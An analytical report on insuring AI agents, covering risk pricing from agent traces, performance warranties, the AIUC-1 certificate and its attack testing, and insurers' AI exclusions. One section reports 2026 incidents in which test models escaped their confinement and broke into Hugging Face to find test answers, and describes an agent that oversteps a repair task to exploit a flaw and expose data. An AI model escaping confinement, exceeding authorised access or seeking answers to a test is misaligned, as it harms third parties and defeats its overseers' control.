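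In one example, an agent repairs a program that misreads dates and then changes a live database. Eight of its ten actions only read, test or check, and score zero for risk. The repair scores 0.081, and the change to the live database, which the agent makes without a trial run, scores 0.621. The formula gives 60% of the weight to the average score and 40% to the highest, for a total of 0.29. That corresponds to a 22.1% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is almost twice that, $12,324, mainly because it includes 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

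Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real logs from coding agents. In the simulation, a single price for everyone using the same product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing from the trace cut the average error to $569, but more accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses. On the real logs, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72% when the method also triggered a review or other safeguard before risky actions, which it did in 18.8% of tasks.

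The $569 figure makes the method look better than it is. The simulation derived both the action scores and the losses from the same hidden probability of failure, so prices based on the scores were bound to do well. On 5,000 real coding logs, the score would rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The dollar losses came from rules calibrated to public incidents, because no body of insurance claims for AI agents exists yet. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the logic of the rules more than the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues therefore present the results as a comparison of pricing policies, not as rates that an insurer should charge.

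### Where performance cover fails

After the sale, a model can meet a different mix of cases, which Prosiegel calls "covariate shift", or the right answer to a familiar case can change, which Prosiegel calls "concept drift". The refund agent would face covariate shift if the retailer started selling furniture, and concept drift if it shortened its returns period. Berger's account suggests that aiSure would pay for both. Armilla's sample terms exclude use with data that is incomplete or misleading relative to the data Armilla tested, so the retailer that started selling furniture might lose its cover just as errors rose.

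An upstream supplier can also change the model without telling anyone. Munich Re's white paper proposes continuous monitoring and, if the underlying model deteriorates, pausing the guarantee or the policy, changing the threshold, or charging more. These measures protect the insurer by returning some of the risk to its customers. If Munich Re paused the policy while the vendor's guarantee to the retailer continued, the vendor would owe the full amount alone. The vendor therefore needs the right to pause its guarantee whenever Munich Re can pause the policy. The relevant exclusion in Armilla's sample terms mentions only the vendor's own changes to its model, so a change by the model provider could lead to a dispute.

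The agreed metric may miss important harms. An agent could wrongly refuse most requests written in Spanish and still keep its overall error rate at 0.5%, if few shoppers wrote in Spanish. It could also reveal one shopper's address in an otherwise correct reply. Neither failure would trigger the refund warranty. Munich Re acknowledges a similar problem with discrimination cover, since the owner of a model that meets the chosen fairness measure can still lose a lawsuit.

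Even with a well-chosen metric, a warranty can create moral hazard. Between 2,000 and 5,125 errors, the retailer in the example recovers the full $80 for each additional mistake, so it has less reason to prevent them. The vendor also has less to lose, although a bad year could raise its next premium. Testing before the sale may offset this by exposing weak models. Measuring the net effect would require comparing similar models with and without warranties, but the sellers' customer stories, such as those in Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance*, mostly describe easier sales.

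Open-ended agents are the hardest to cover. If a retailer tells an agent to "improve customer satisfaction", the agent might rewrite the returns policy, issue vouchers or email every customer, and errors are hard to count without an agreed list of correct actions. Pricing from traces does not solve this. Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role, restricted permissions and comparable past tasks, and exclude agents that set themselves new goals.

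Trout and colleagues expect performance guarantees to become a smaller share of affirmative AI cover. They make this prediction in a footnote to their July 2026 blueprint, where they describe the guarantees as narrower than other products but give no figures. Trout's employer sells broader policies for agents and would benefit if he were right. Nobody seems to have replied directly to the prediction. Armilla's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* quotes a much more optimistic forecast from the research firm IDC, that 90% of AI vendors will rely on insured performance guarantees by 2028. Both forecasts could be right if warranties spread quickly but broader policies grow faster.

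The sellers' products give the blueprint's prediction some support. In April 2025 Armilla and Chaucer launched a liability policy that pays for legal claims arising from false outputs and declining performance. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the policy built on their earlier warranty, after customers sought broader liability protection. Munich Re has also extended aiSure beyond accuracy guarantees to liabilities such as discrimination and copyright infringement.

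## AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup that employs Trout, offers something broader than a performance warranty, which covers one measurable promise about a model. AIUC publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, certifies agents that meet it and arranges insurance for them. When the company launched in July 2025, co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that regulation was "hard to get right" and that AI developers were already retreating from their voluntary safety commitments. He presented insurance as a third way to make firms take care. He compared the certificate to SOC 2, an auditor's report on data security that business customers often demand from software suppliers.

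### What the standard requires

AIUC reproduced the July 2026 release of its standard in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The release has 51 requirements in six areas. The data and privacy requirements limit what information an agent can reach or reveal, and the security requirements deal with attacks and unauthorised actions. The safety requirements cover harmful or off-topic output, and the reliability requirements cover invented answers and misuse of connected software tools. Under accountability, a company must keep logs, vet its suppliers, plan for failures and name the people who approve changes. The last area, society, has two requirements, against using an agent for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

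An agent's abilities determine which requirements apply, so a voice agent and a coding agent face different tests. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, there are 130 controls under the requirements, half mandatory and half optional.

A buyer might expect some of the optional items to be compulsory. AIUC's submission uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The vendor would show that its agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits and that a log records each tool call. Approval by a person before a sensitive action is a supplemental control, which the vendor may leave out. The requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to let users pause or stop the agent are also optional. A certified refund agent could therefore pay out $80 at a time without any employee reviewing the decision.

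AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Early in 2026 it merged two pairs of overlapping requirements. The July release also contains two requirements aimed largely at coding agents. They are probably later additions, because they are numbered last in their areas. One covers passwords and access keys. The vendor should detect them when users paste them into a prompt, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and store them securely. The other covers the safety of the code itself. For example, the agent should use established login software instead of writing its own, and the vendor should check that any software package the agent recommends exists. Coding agents sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register an invented name and use it to distribute malicious code.

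### ElevenLabs, from scoping to certificate

ElevenLabs sells a platform on which businesses build voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. On February 11, 2026, it announced that it was the first company with a live insurance policy based on AIUC-1 (ElevenLabs, 2026). Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, says certification has four stages and usually takes four to eight weeks.

Certification starts with a gap assessment, in which the vendor and AIUC establish what the agent can do and compare its existing policies and safeguards with the standard. The vendor then fixes the gaps. Next, AIUC attacks the live system, for instance by trying to make the agent invent facts, reveal private data or obey instructions hidden in a document. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says that the auditor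 assesses the controls and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the material. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter.

ElevenLabs reported that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It did not publish how many they failed or what score they needed. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. An agent that gave a bad response to 0.7% of tests would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 417. The 0.7% rate is higher than the refund agent's 0.5%, but the two are not directly comparable because AIUC's tests are deliberate attacks, while most shoppers ask ordinary questions.

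The platform's certificate does not cover every agent that customers build on it. AIUC says in its submission that a separate check is needed because a supplier's certificate does not show that a particular business has configured and controlled the product properly. For example, a retailer could build an agent on a certified platform but load last year's returns policy into it. ElevenLabs tells customers that its built-in safeguards take them up to 75% of the way to their own certificates. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, obtained a certificate for its enquiry agent in four weeks.

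### Who is insured, against what, and for how much

TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, describes a policy issued to ElevenLabs that covers financial loss from invented answers and data leakage. Traditional insurers back the policy. Limebear, however, describes insurance for the agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. The public accounts do not make clear whether those customers are policyholders, whether they can claim directly, or whether they first need their own certificates.

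The difference could affect how much a customer gets paid. In the earlier example of a $2 million data leak, the vendor's contract capped what it owed the retailer at $120,000. Even if the vendor had $5 million of liability insurance, its insurer would pay the retailer no more than $120,000. A policy that insured the retailer directly could cover the whole loss.

The second publicised case involves Lovable, whose customers build software by describing it to a coding agent. Lovable (2026) announced its certificate on July 22 without mentioning insurance. Gustafsson (2026), in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, says that the process covered 75 risks and that an accredited auditor reviewed the work. Three weeks later, Stan (2026), in *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's*, reported that customers using a certified agent are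 insured through Lloyd's of London against the failures that the standard is meant to prevent. A broad reading of that description would include insecure code, leaked passwords and wrong answers, but only the policy's wording could confirm this.

Stan also writes that the certifying body "underwrites the risk". Underwriting can mean choosing and pricing risks or paying the claims. Lloyd's is a marketplace where groups of investors, called syndicates, take on risks, so syndicates probably pay most or all of the claims in Lovable's case. AIUC would struggle to do so alone, since it had raised $15 million by February 2026, according to TBPN Digest, while Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on stand-alone AI policies at $50 million. That figure describes the whole market. Neither ElevenLabs nor Lovable has published its own limit, and the insurers' names, price, deductible and exclusions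 are also undisclosed.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including invented answers that originate in the model. They worry about correlated losses, because three model providers supply over 80% of the business market. But invented answers are among the main losses that AIUC's insurance is supposed to cover. If ElevenLabs' policy had this exclusion, the insurer might pay when a badly written instruction led the agent to give a wrong answer, but refuse when the model produced the same answer on its own.

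To apply such an exclusion, an insurer would have to find the cause. Trout and colleagues suggest running the customer's question through the bare model, without the vendor's software, and checking the agent's instructions and the documents it retrieved. They concede that the exclusion is effectively unenforceable without good records. AIUC-1 tells companies to log inputs, processing steps and outputs, but states only that they "may" log the full chain of an agent's actions and protect the logs against tampering.

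### Four standards and one invented answer

Suppose the refund agent tells a shopper she has 60 days to return headphones, when the retailer's policy allows 30. She tries to return them after 45 days, and the retailer refuses. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the retailer would probably have to honour the agent's answer. Four published standards set very different requirements for companies that want to prevent such errors.

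Trout and colleagues compared AIUC-1 with three other frameworks, using invented answers to illustrate the comparison. ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers how an organisation manages AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance. STAR for AI, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, concentrates on cybersecurity.

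| Standard | What it asks about invented answers | Who checks | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Define and document how the organisation verifies its AI systems; no mention of invented answers | A certifier with outside accreditation | Every few years |
| NIST framework | Measure and reduce "confabulations", as a recommendation | Nobody; NIST offers no certificate | Every few years |
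| STAR for AI | Validate outputs in general; no specific control | A certifying auditor | Not known |
| AIUC-1 | Install safeguards, commission outside tests every three months and plan for costly errors | An auditor approved by AIUC, and AIUC itself | Every quarter |

Under ISO 42001, the refund agent's vendor would have to show that it had a documented method for checking the agent. The vendor could choose the method and would not have to look for invented return periods. NIST's supplement on generative AI identifies this problem and suggests technical remedies, but a vendor can ignore them without losing anything. The matrix of controls behind STAR for AI would cover the false return period only as one kind of invalid output.

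AIUC-1 has three requirements on invented answers. The vendor must have safeguards against them, such as fact-checking software or citations to the retailer's policy. Outside experts must test for them at least every three months. The vendor must also have a plan for invented answers that cause customers substantial financial loss, with a named person in charge and immediate steps such as freezing the agent. Calling the insurer is an optional part of the plan.

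The published text is less strict than the comparison suggests. Trout and colleagues say that AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards and that an agent must reach set benchmarks in the tests. However, the July release lists fact-checking and citations as examples of what a vendor could do, and its testing requirement sets no maximum error rate. AIUC keeps a more detailed register of the evidence it expects, but a retailer would need the pass mark to know how often a certified agent may invent a returns policy.

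The example of invented answers also favours AIUC-1, which has requirements written for them. The comparison would be closer for other failures. STAR for AI covers security across the supply chain, including cloud companies, whereas AIUC-1 has no controls for cloud hosts and model providers and only calls for the vendor to vet them. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also call AIUC-1 rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target", and say the ISO standards are more flexible and need less revision.

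### Certifying a process and testing a product

The main difference in the table is between certifying how a company works and testing what its product does. A management-process auditor checks whether the refund agent's vendor assigns responsibility for errors, reviews them and keeps records. The vendor could pass even if its agent often gave wrong answers, as long as the vendor had noticed the problem and was handling it under its own rules. A product tester asks the agent about return periods and counts the wrong answers.

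A process certificate still applies after the product changes. If the model provider releases an update, a vendor with a good process should retest the agent before adopting the update, whereas earlier test results describe only the old version. AIUC-1 combines the two approaches by also requiring vendors to test significant changes internally and have a named person approve them. But AIUC runs its own tests quarterly, so an agent could run on a new model for almost three months before AIUC tests it again.

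AIUC acknowledges this weakness of fixed schedules in its submission and recommends that financial firms reassess an agent whenever its model, instructions, data sources, tools or permissions change materially. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to ask which agent, model version and tools the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. He notes that a vendor decides what counts as its "agent" because AIUC-1 does not define the term. The vendor could get a simple version that answers questions certified, then sell one that also issues refunds.

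### Why join a certificate to insurance?

A certifier with no money at stake loses little by passing a weak product, at least until its reputation suffers. Trout and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with AI assurance. By some estimates, more than 500 firms sell it in the UK alone, and few if any hold certificates from the national accreditation body. An insurer pays when it misjudges a product, so it has a reason to demand tests that predict real losses and to refuse vendors that fail them. Property insurers had a similar motive in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment.

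Certification and insurance can also make each other cheaper. Test results can help an insurer limit adverse selection, and an audit the vendor has already paid for saves the insurer from assessing the vendor from scratch. The vendor gets a certificate to show customers and, if the insurer trusts the results, a lower premium.

Insurance also gives the vendor a reason to keep its safeguards running between audits. Trout and colleagues point out that an insurer can refuse a claim because of a lapse in compliance. But a retailer relying on the insurance might learn of a lapse only after a loss, when the insurer refuses to pay.

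### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, thinks the resulting incentives raise the most serious question about AIUC-1. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. A demanding test protects whoever pays the claims, but each extra certificate can bring AIUC more business.

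ISO 42001 separates these roles. One organisation publishes the standard, other bodies certify companies against it, and accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers. AIUC-1 has no outside accreditor. The vendor also chooses its own auditor from AIUC's list, and auditors compete for repeat business, which can discourage close scrutiny. Poor SOC 2 audits have shown how lax auditors can become. ElevenLabs is also a technical contributor that helps shape AIUC-1's requirements for voice agents.

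Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt and the agencies gave inflated ratings. According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason not to certify too leniently, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. The rating agencies did not have to compensate investors when the debt they had rated went bad.

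The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, which it has not disclosed. Suppose it earns $36,000 in fees and commission from a weak agent that has a 5% chance of causing a $1 million claim, so the expected claim is $50,000. If outside insurers pay all of it, AIUC gains $36,000 by approving the agent. If AIUC pays half, its expected loss is $25,000 and it still expects to gain $11,000. Refusing the agent would be more profitable only if AIUC bore more than 72% of the claim.

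That calculation leaves out the longer term. Insurers that kept paying for AIUC's mistakes would raise their prices or stop working with it, and its certificates would then be worth much less. They could also insist on seeing the test results before agreeing to cover an agent. This is a stronger check than most certifiers face, but it depends on insurers noticing the mistakes. If serious claims are rare, a lenient certifier can look successful for years.

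The same conflict affects the comparison of the four standards. Trout led the report, which discloses in a footnote that three of its authors work for AIUC, although the title page lists four. According to the footnote, they tried to limit the conflict by judging every standard on the same points, using only published texts and including AIUC-1's disadvantages. Co-authors from other organisations reviewed the section for accuracy and fairness but took no position on AIUC-1's merits. These steps make errors less likely, but AIUC still had influence over which points to compare, and those points include two on which its standard does best, frequent revision and performance tests.

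AIUC also disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and said it was therefore not asking regulators to favour any particular certificate. It supported letting financial firms use any equivalent method, as long as the assessors' competence, independence and conflicts of interest were transparent. It warned that reliance on a few assessors or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence", a risk that would grow if AIUC itself succeeded. AIUC added that certification does not guarantee safety or transfer accountability away from the firm that uses the agent.

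### Whether certified agents cause fewer losses

Nobody appears to have published figures showing that agents certified under AIUC-1 cause fewer or smaller losses than others. Neither the number of tests an agent has gone through nor an insurer's willingness to cover it is evidence of this, since a high premium or a low limit can make even a risky agent worth insuring. Trout and colleagues treat the question as open and expect insurers to learn from the first years of frequent audits which controls reduce losses and which tests best predict claims.

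A useful study would need the number and cost of incidents involving certified and uncertified agents, along with how much work each agent did and how much money or data it could reach. It would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek a certificate, since their agents might have fewer losses even if certification changed nothing. It could do this by comparing companies that have certificates with similar ones that have applied and are waiting for an audit.

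Testing whether certification reduces serious claims would take a large study. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents cause a serious claim each year and certification cuts that to 1%. Researchers would need to follow about 2,300 certified and 2,300 uncertified agents for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. Smaller incidents and near misses are more common, so researchers could get an answer sooner by studying those. AIUC has proposed that financial firms classify both in a standard way, recording what failed, how long it took to notice and which control limited the damage.

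AIUC's quarterly tests could provide weaker evidence even earlier. If AIUC ran the same set of attacks on each agent every quarter and published the failure rates, buyers could see whether certified agents were improving. Comparing those rates with later insurance claims would show whether the tests measure anything that matters to an insurer.

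## Insurers' exclusions for generative AI

Policies written for AI agents, such as those tied to AIUC-1, are still rare. Most businesses depend on ordinary insurance, much of it drafted before generative AI was widely used. An American retailer would normally hold commercial general liability insurance, which pays when the business is liable for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, gave insurers three forms for excluding generative AI from this cover.

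### The three Verisk forms

An insurer uses one of these forms by attaching it to a policy. Verisk described them to Insurance Journal as follows.

| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes when they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
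| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (goods sold and work finished) | Bodily injury and property damage |

None of the forms would change much for an ordinary refund error, because general liability insurance seldom covers a purely financial loss. But if the refund agent told a shopper that her faulty heater was safe to keep using and it then set fire to her house, CG 40 47 could remove the retailer's cover for the damage. If the agent falsely accused her of fraud in an email to her bank, either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could remove the retailer's cover for her defamation claim.

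The scope of the forms depends heavily on the phrase "arising out of". American courts often take it to require only some causal connection, although they also tend to resolve doubts about an exclusion in the policyholder's favour. Suppose an employee uses a chatbot to tidy up a press release, and a competitor sues over a false statement that the employee wrote herself. The insurer could refuse the claim on a broad reading because AI helped produce the document, whereas a narrow reading would require AI to be the source of the false statement. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret AI exclusions.

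ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, also defines generative AI broadly, to include any machine-learning model that is trained on data and has the "ability to create content or responses". A language model that only sorts refund requests into "approve" and "refuse" still has that ability. The definition does not distinguish a company's own AI from a service it rents. Analysts quoted in Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* expect this to matter when customers make claims.

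The ISO forms are optional, so an insurer can attach one to a risky customer's policy and leave it off another's. An insurer that wants to exclude AI no longer has to draft its own exclusion. ISO wording appears in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026), so a business that shops around may meet the same exclusion from several insurers.

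### Berkley's wider exclusion

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote an AI exclusion for directors and officers insurance, which covers claims against a company's managers; errors and omissions insurance, which covers faulty professional services; and fiduciary insurance, which covers the running of employee benefit plans. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the exclusion as applying to "any actual or alleged use" of AI and to products "incorporating" it. The exclusion also applies to a company's AI policies, staff training, public statements about AI and failure to notice AI content from somebody else.

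Berkley's exclusion would affect the refund service much more than the ISO forms would. If the retailer sued the agent vendor over thousands of wrong refunds, the vendor would normally turn to its errors and omissions insurer, which does cover financial losses. With the exclusion in that policy, the vendor would have to pay for the losses itself. The retailer's directors could also lose their cover if shareholders sued them for exaggerating the agent's accuracy.

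An exclusion containing the word "alleged" could apply even when the AI was not at fault. A liability insurer's duty to pay for a defence usually depends on what the claimant alleges. If a claimant mistakenly blamed an AI system for an employee's decision, the employer might therefore have to pay its own lawyers.

### Filed, approved and used

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026, and cites an April report by The Information that state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests. Analysts quoted by Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents, put approvals at only about 41%, but outright refusals at less than 1%. Pending requests may explain part of the difference.

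Approval permits an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG filed an exclusion but has no current plan to use it. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* reports that CG 40 47, one of the ISO forms, is "beginning to appear" on policies, and Gallagher sees many policies as a broker. Nobody has published a count of the policies that carry these exclusions. The filings therefore show how many insurers want the option of excluding AI, but the number that have taken cover away from a customer may be far smaller.

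Counting the forms would also miss some reductions in cover. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, warns that insurers can achieve the same result as an exclusion by revising a definition or adding a condition. A retailer could then lose cover for its AI agent at renewal even if the words "AI exclusion" don't appear in the policy.

### Silent coverage and the agent that had permission

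In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND examined insurers' filings. As Hinton recounts, they sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them and those whose policies do neither. The last group was the largest, though they identified it by elimination. An insurer can belong to different groups for different kinds of policy.

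Under a silent policy, coverage usually depends on the legal nature of the claim. If the refund agent leaks shoppers' addresses, the retailer would claim on its cyber insurance. If faulty software loses the retailer money, the vendor would claim on its errors and omissions policy. If the retailer's hiring tool rejects older applicants, their claims fall under the retailer's employment practices insurance. Jones Day (2026), a firm whose advice is aimed at policyholders, adds that cyber or property insurance may pay for business interrupted by a failed AI system. A claim that the refund agent discriminated against customers is harder to match to a policy, since employment policies mainly cover claims by staff and applicants.

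Cyber policies also may not cover losses from an agent that misuses access it was properly given. They typically cover losses from a security event, such as unauthorised access to a computer system. If a thief steals the refund agent's password and issues 5,000 refunds of $80 to himself, the $400,000 loss may be covered as a conventional intrusion. If the agent instead misreads a new returns policy and issues 5,000 refunds of $80 to shoppers who aren't entitled to them, the retailer loses the same amount. But the insurer could argue that no security event took place, because nobody broke in and the agent used only the permissions it had.

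Claims Journal gives the example of an agent that a company lets into its network to repair weaknesses, but which then exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data. The agent goes beyond its task, but the company had authorised its access. Whether the policy covers the loss may depend on how it defines a "user". CSIS notes that if the word means an employee or a contractor, a rogue agent's actions may not be covered.

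### How insurers responded to the 2026 breakouts

Incidents involving AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave insurers a reason to look at these definitions. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their safeguards turned off. The models found a flaw in the software confining them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looking for the answers to the test. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breakouts. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

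For Hugging Face, this was the kind of intrusion that cyber insurance is already designed for, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it had no agreed terms for seeking compensation. The position of the firm that runs the agent is less clear, because it gave the agent its task and tools, and no outsider attacked the firm.

MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing and adapting their cyber wording by late August, according to Claims Journal. QBE was the clearest, saying that losses remain within the cyber policy if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That would help with the thief in the refund example, but it doesn't settle the case of the agent that misread the policy. Beazley said that customers want broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it was developing new coverage. Ryan Kratz of MSIG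 USA said insurers would need to keep reviewing their language. These were statements of intention, and a policyholder would need to see the revised wording.

Claims Journal reported that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. Greg Eskins of the insurance broker Marsh said underwriters recognised the importance of continuing to cover AI-related events. But some in the industry were discussing two targeted exclusions, one for an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, and another for a single model's failure that harms many companies. ISO confirmed on July 10 that it was already drafting exclusions for AI agents. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face break-in eleven days later, so that incident can't have prompted the work.

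### Fifty-five threats and 26 insurance products

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to map which AI losses insurers cover. They listed 55 threats, from invented answers to deepfake fraud, and 26 products as of May 2026: 14 that offer AI cover, six ordinary kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded all 1,430 combinations of threat and product from public material, which AI models helped to find, and then discussed their disagreements.

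Leung and colleagues coded 243 combinations as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. The other 969 were irrelevant or lacked enough public evidence. Among the 461 combinations with a position, 53% were affirmative. That is a share of combinations, not of AI losses, and Leung and colleagues call it an upper bound because they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, without seeing the contract. The percentage also depends on which products they chose, so it could rise if another startup launched an AI policy, even before anybody bought it.

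A second map, from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, gives nearly the opposite impression. It compares 14 AI risks with eight ordinary kinds of corporate insurance. CSIS reports that it marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded and only 13 as fully available. Some of those 90 are probably losses that the policy has never covered, with or without AI. But the contrast between the two maps suggests that most express AI cover is in specialist products, which a business must buy separately.

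The coding is more useful for comparing individual products. Berkley's exclusion for managers' and professional liability removed cover for 39 threats. The ISO forms removed it for three, because Leung and colleagues counted only the threats that the wording directly captures. They expect the forms to reach further in practice if courts read "arising out of" broadly. For deployers, one of the least protected risks was employees' use of unapproved AI tools. Several exclusions applied to it, and no product expressly covered it.

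Leung and colleagues also refer to a companion study that matched the same threats to 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat but had only three affirmative entries. Model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, had seven such entries but no recorded incidents. Drift can still cause harm. Munich Re has described a claim of this kind on its performance cover, but a slow decline in a company's fraud detection is unlikely to make the news.

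### Where incidents and lawsuits have occurred

The same weakness affects the numbers that Romanosky and Robinson collected. Besides the filings, they examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits. According to Hinton, 599 of the incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) accused AI developers of violating intellectual property rights or training their models improperly. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that ordinary deployers "barely register in the data yet".

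This could mean that deployers' losses are small, but these sources would miss many of them anyway. The refund agent's 1,000 errors a year would not lead to a public incident report or a federal lawsuit, because the retailer would absorb the loss from most of them and shoppers would rarely sue over $80. Trout and colleagues point out that companies settle many larger disputes out of court and lawsuits often end months or years after the event.

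Businesses have made few insurance claims over AI so far. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date". So insurers seem to be excluding AI mainly because they fear future losses, and they most fear a loss that affects many customers at once.

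### Why shared models worry insurers

The warranty policy priced earlier had a 10% chance of paying $250,000 and a premium of $40,000. An insurer that sells 1,000 of these policies collects $40 million and expects to pay $25 million in claims. If the agents fail independently, total payouts will typically differ from that expected amount by about $2.4 million (one standard deviation). The insurer's $15 million margin is more than six times that, so it is very unlikely to lose money on claims.

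If all the agents run on one model and fail together, the insurer still expects to pay $25 million a year, but it pays nothing in nine years out of ten and $250 million in the tenth. The standard deviation is now $75 million. In the bad year, claims exceed premiums by $210 million, and the insurer must have that money available every year. If investors want a 10% return for providing it, that adds about $21,000 per policy to the $40,000 premium.

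Real portfolios would fall between these extremes, because retailers configure their agents differently. For *n* policies, each with a chance *p* of a payout and a correlation ρ between any two of them:

Standard deviation = payout × √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation, 1,000 policies | As a share of expected payouts | The same share with 10,000 policies |
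|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $2.4 million | 9% | 3% |
| 0.05 | $16.9 million | 68% | 67% |
| 1 | $75 million | 300% | 300% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between losses makes the standard deviation of total losses seven times as large. An insurer with independent risks becomes safer relative to its size as it sells more policies, but this correlation removes most of that benefit. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, said insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

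Insurers face a similar problem with hurricanes, but they can map a storm's path and measure its wind speed. They have no comparable measure for a faulty model update, and they may not know which of their customers use the model. The shared cause can also be what Romanosky and Robinson call a "legal shock", in which a court ruling makes a widespread practice unlawful. If the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* win, for instance, other vendors of screening software could face similar claims even though their products work as before.

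An insurer can limit the total it will pay for one provider's failure, or insure businesses that use different models. It could also pass part of the risk to investors through a catastrophe bond, which pays out when a specified event occurs. Leung and colleagues say nobody has agreed on a suitable event for AI, because a provider's outage or withdrawal of a model may not match the losses businesses suffer. They found no public product that covers the accumulated loss from a model provider's failure.

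### A retreat, or a step towards priced cover?

According to CSIS, insurers have often made new technologies safer by requiring precautions in return for cover. It sees the AI exclusions as a retreat from that role, because most insurers are securing the right to refuse cover whatever precautions the customer takes. Deployers are badly placed to bear the resulting losses, since their contracts already limit what they can recover from AI suppliers.

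Suppose the heater fire causes $600,000 of damage and the retailer has only $200,000. General liability insurance with a high enough limit would pay the shopper in full. With CG 40 47 attached to the policy, she might recover only a third and bear the other $400,000 herself. The exclusion gives the retailer a stronger reason to check what its agent tells people about dangerous products, but that incentive is limited by the $200,000 the retailer has to lose.

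On the other reading, exclusions help create a market for AI insurance. A business has little reason to buy a separate AI policy while its existing one may cover the same loss at no extra cost, and an insurer can't charge for a risk it has never identified. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, argues that underwriters who can't exclude a risk might refuse to insure the customer at all. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect policies that expressly cover AI to grow as cyber insurance did.

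In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. This is some evidence of demand, but buyers may not purchase the cover they say they want, and some of the new products exclude companies that simply use another company's AI service. For example, AXA XL's generative AI extension covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

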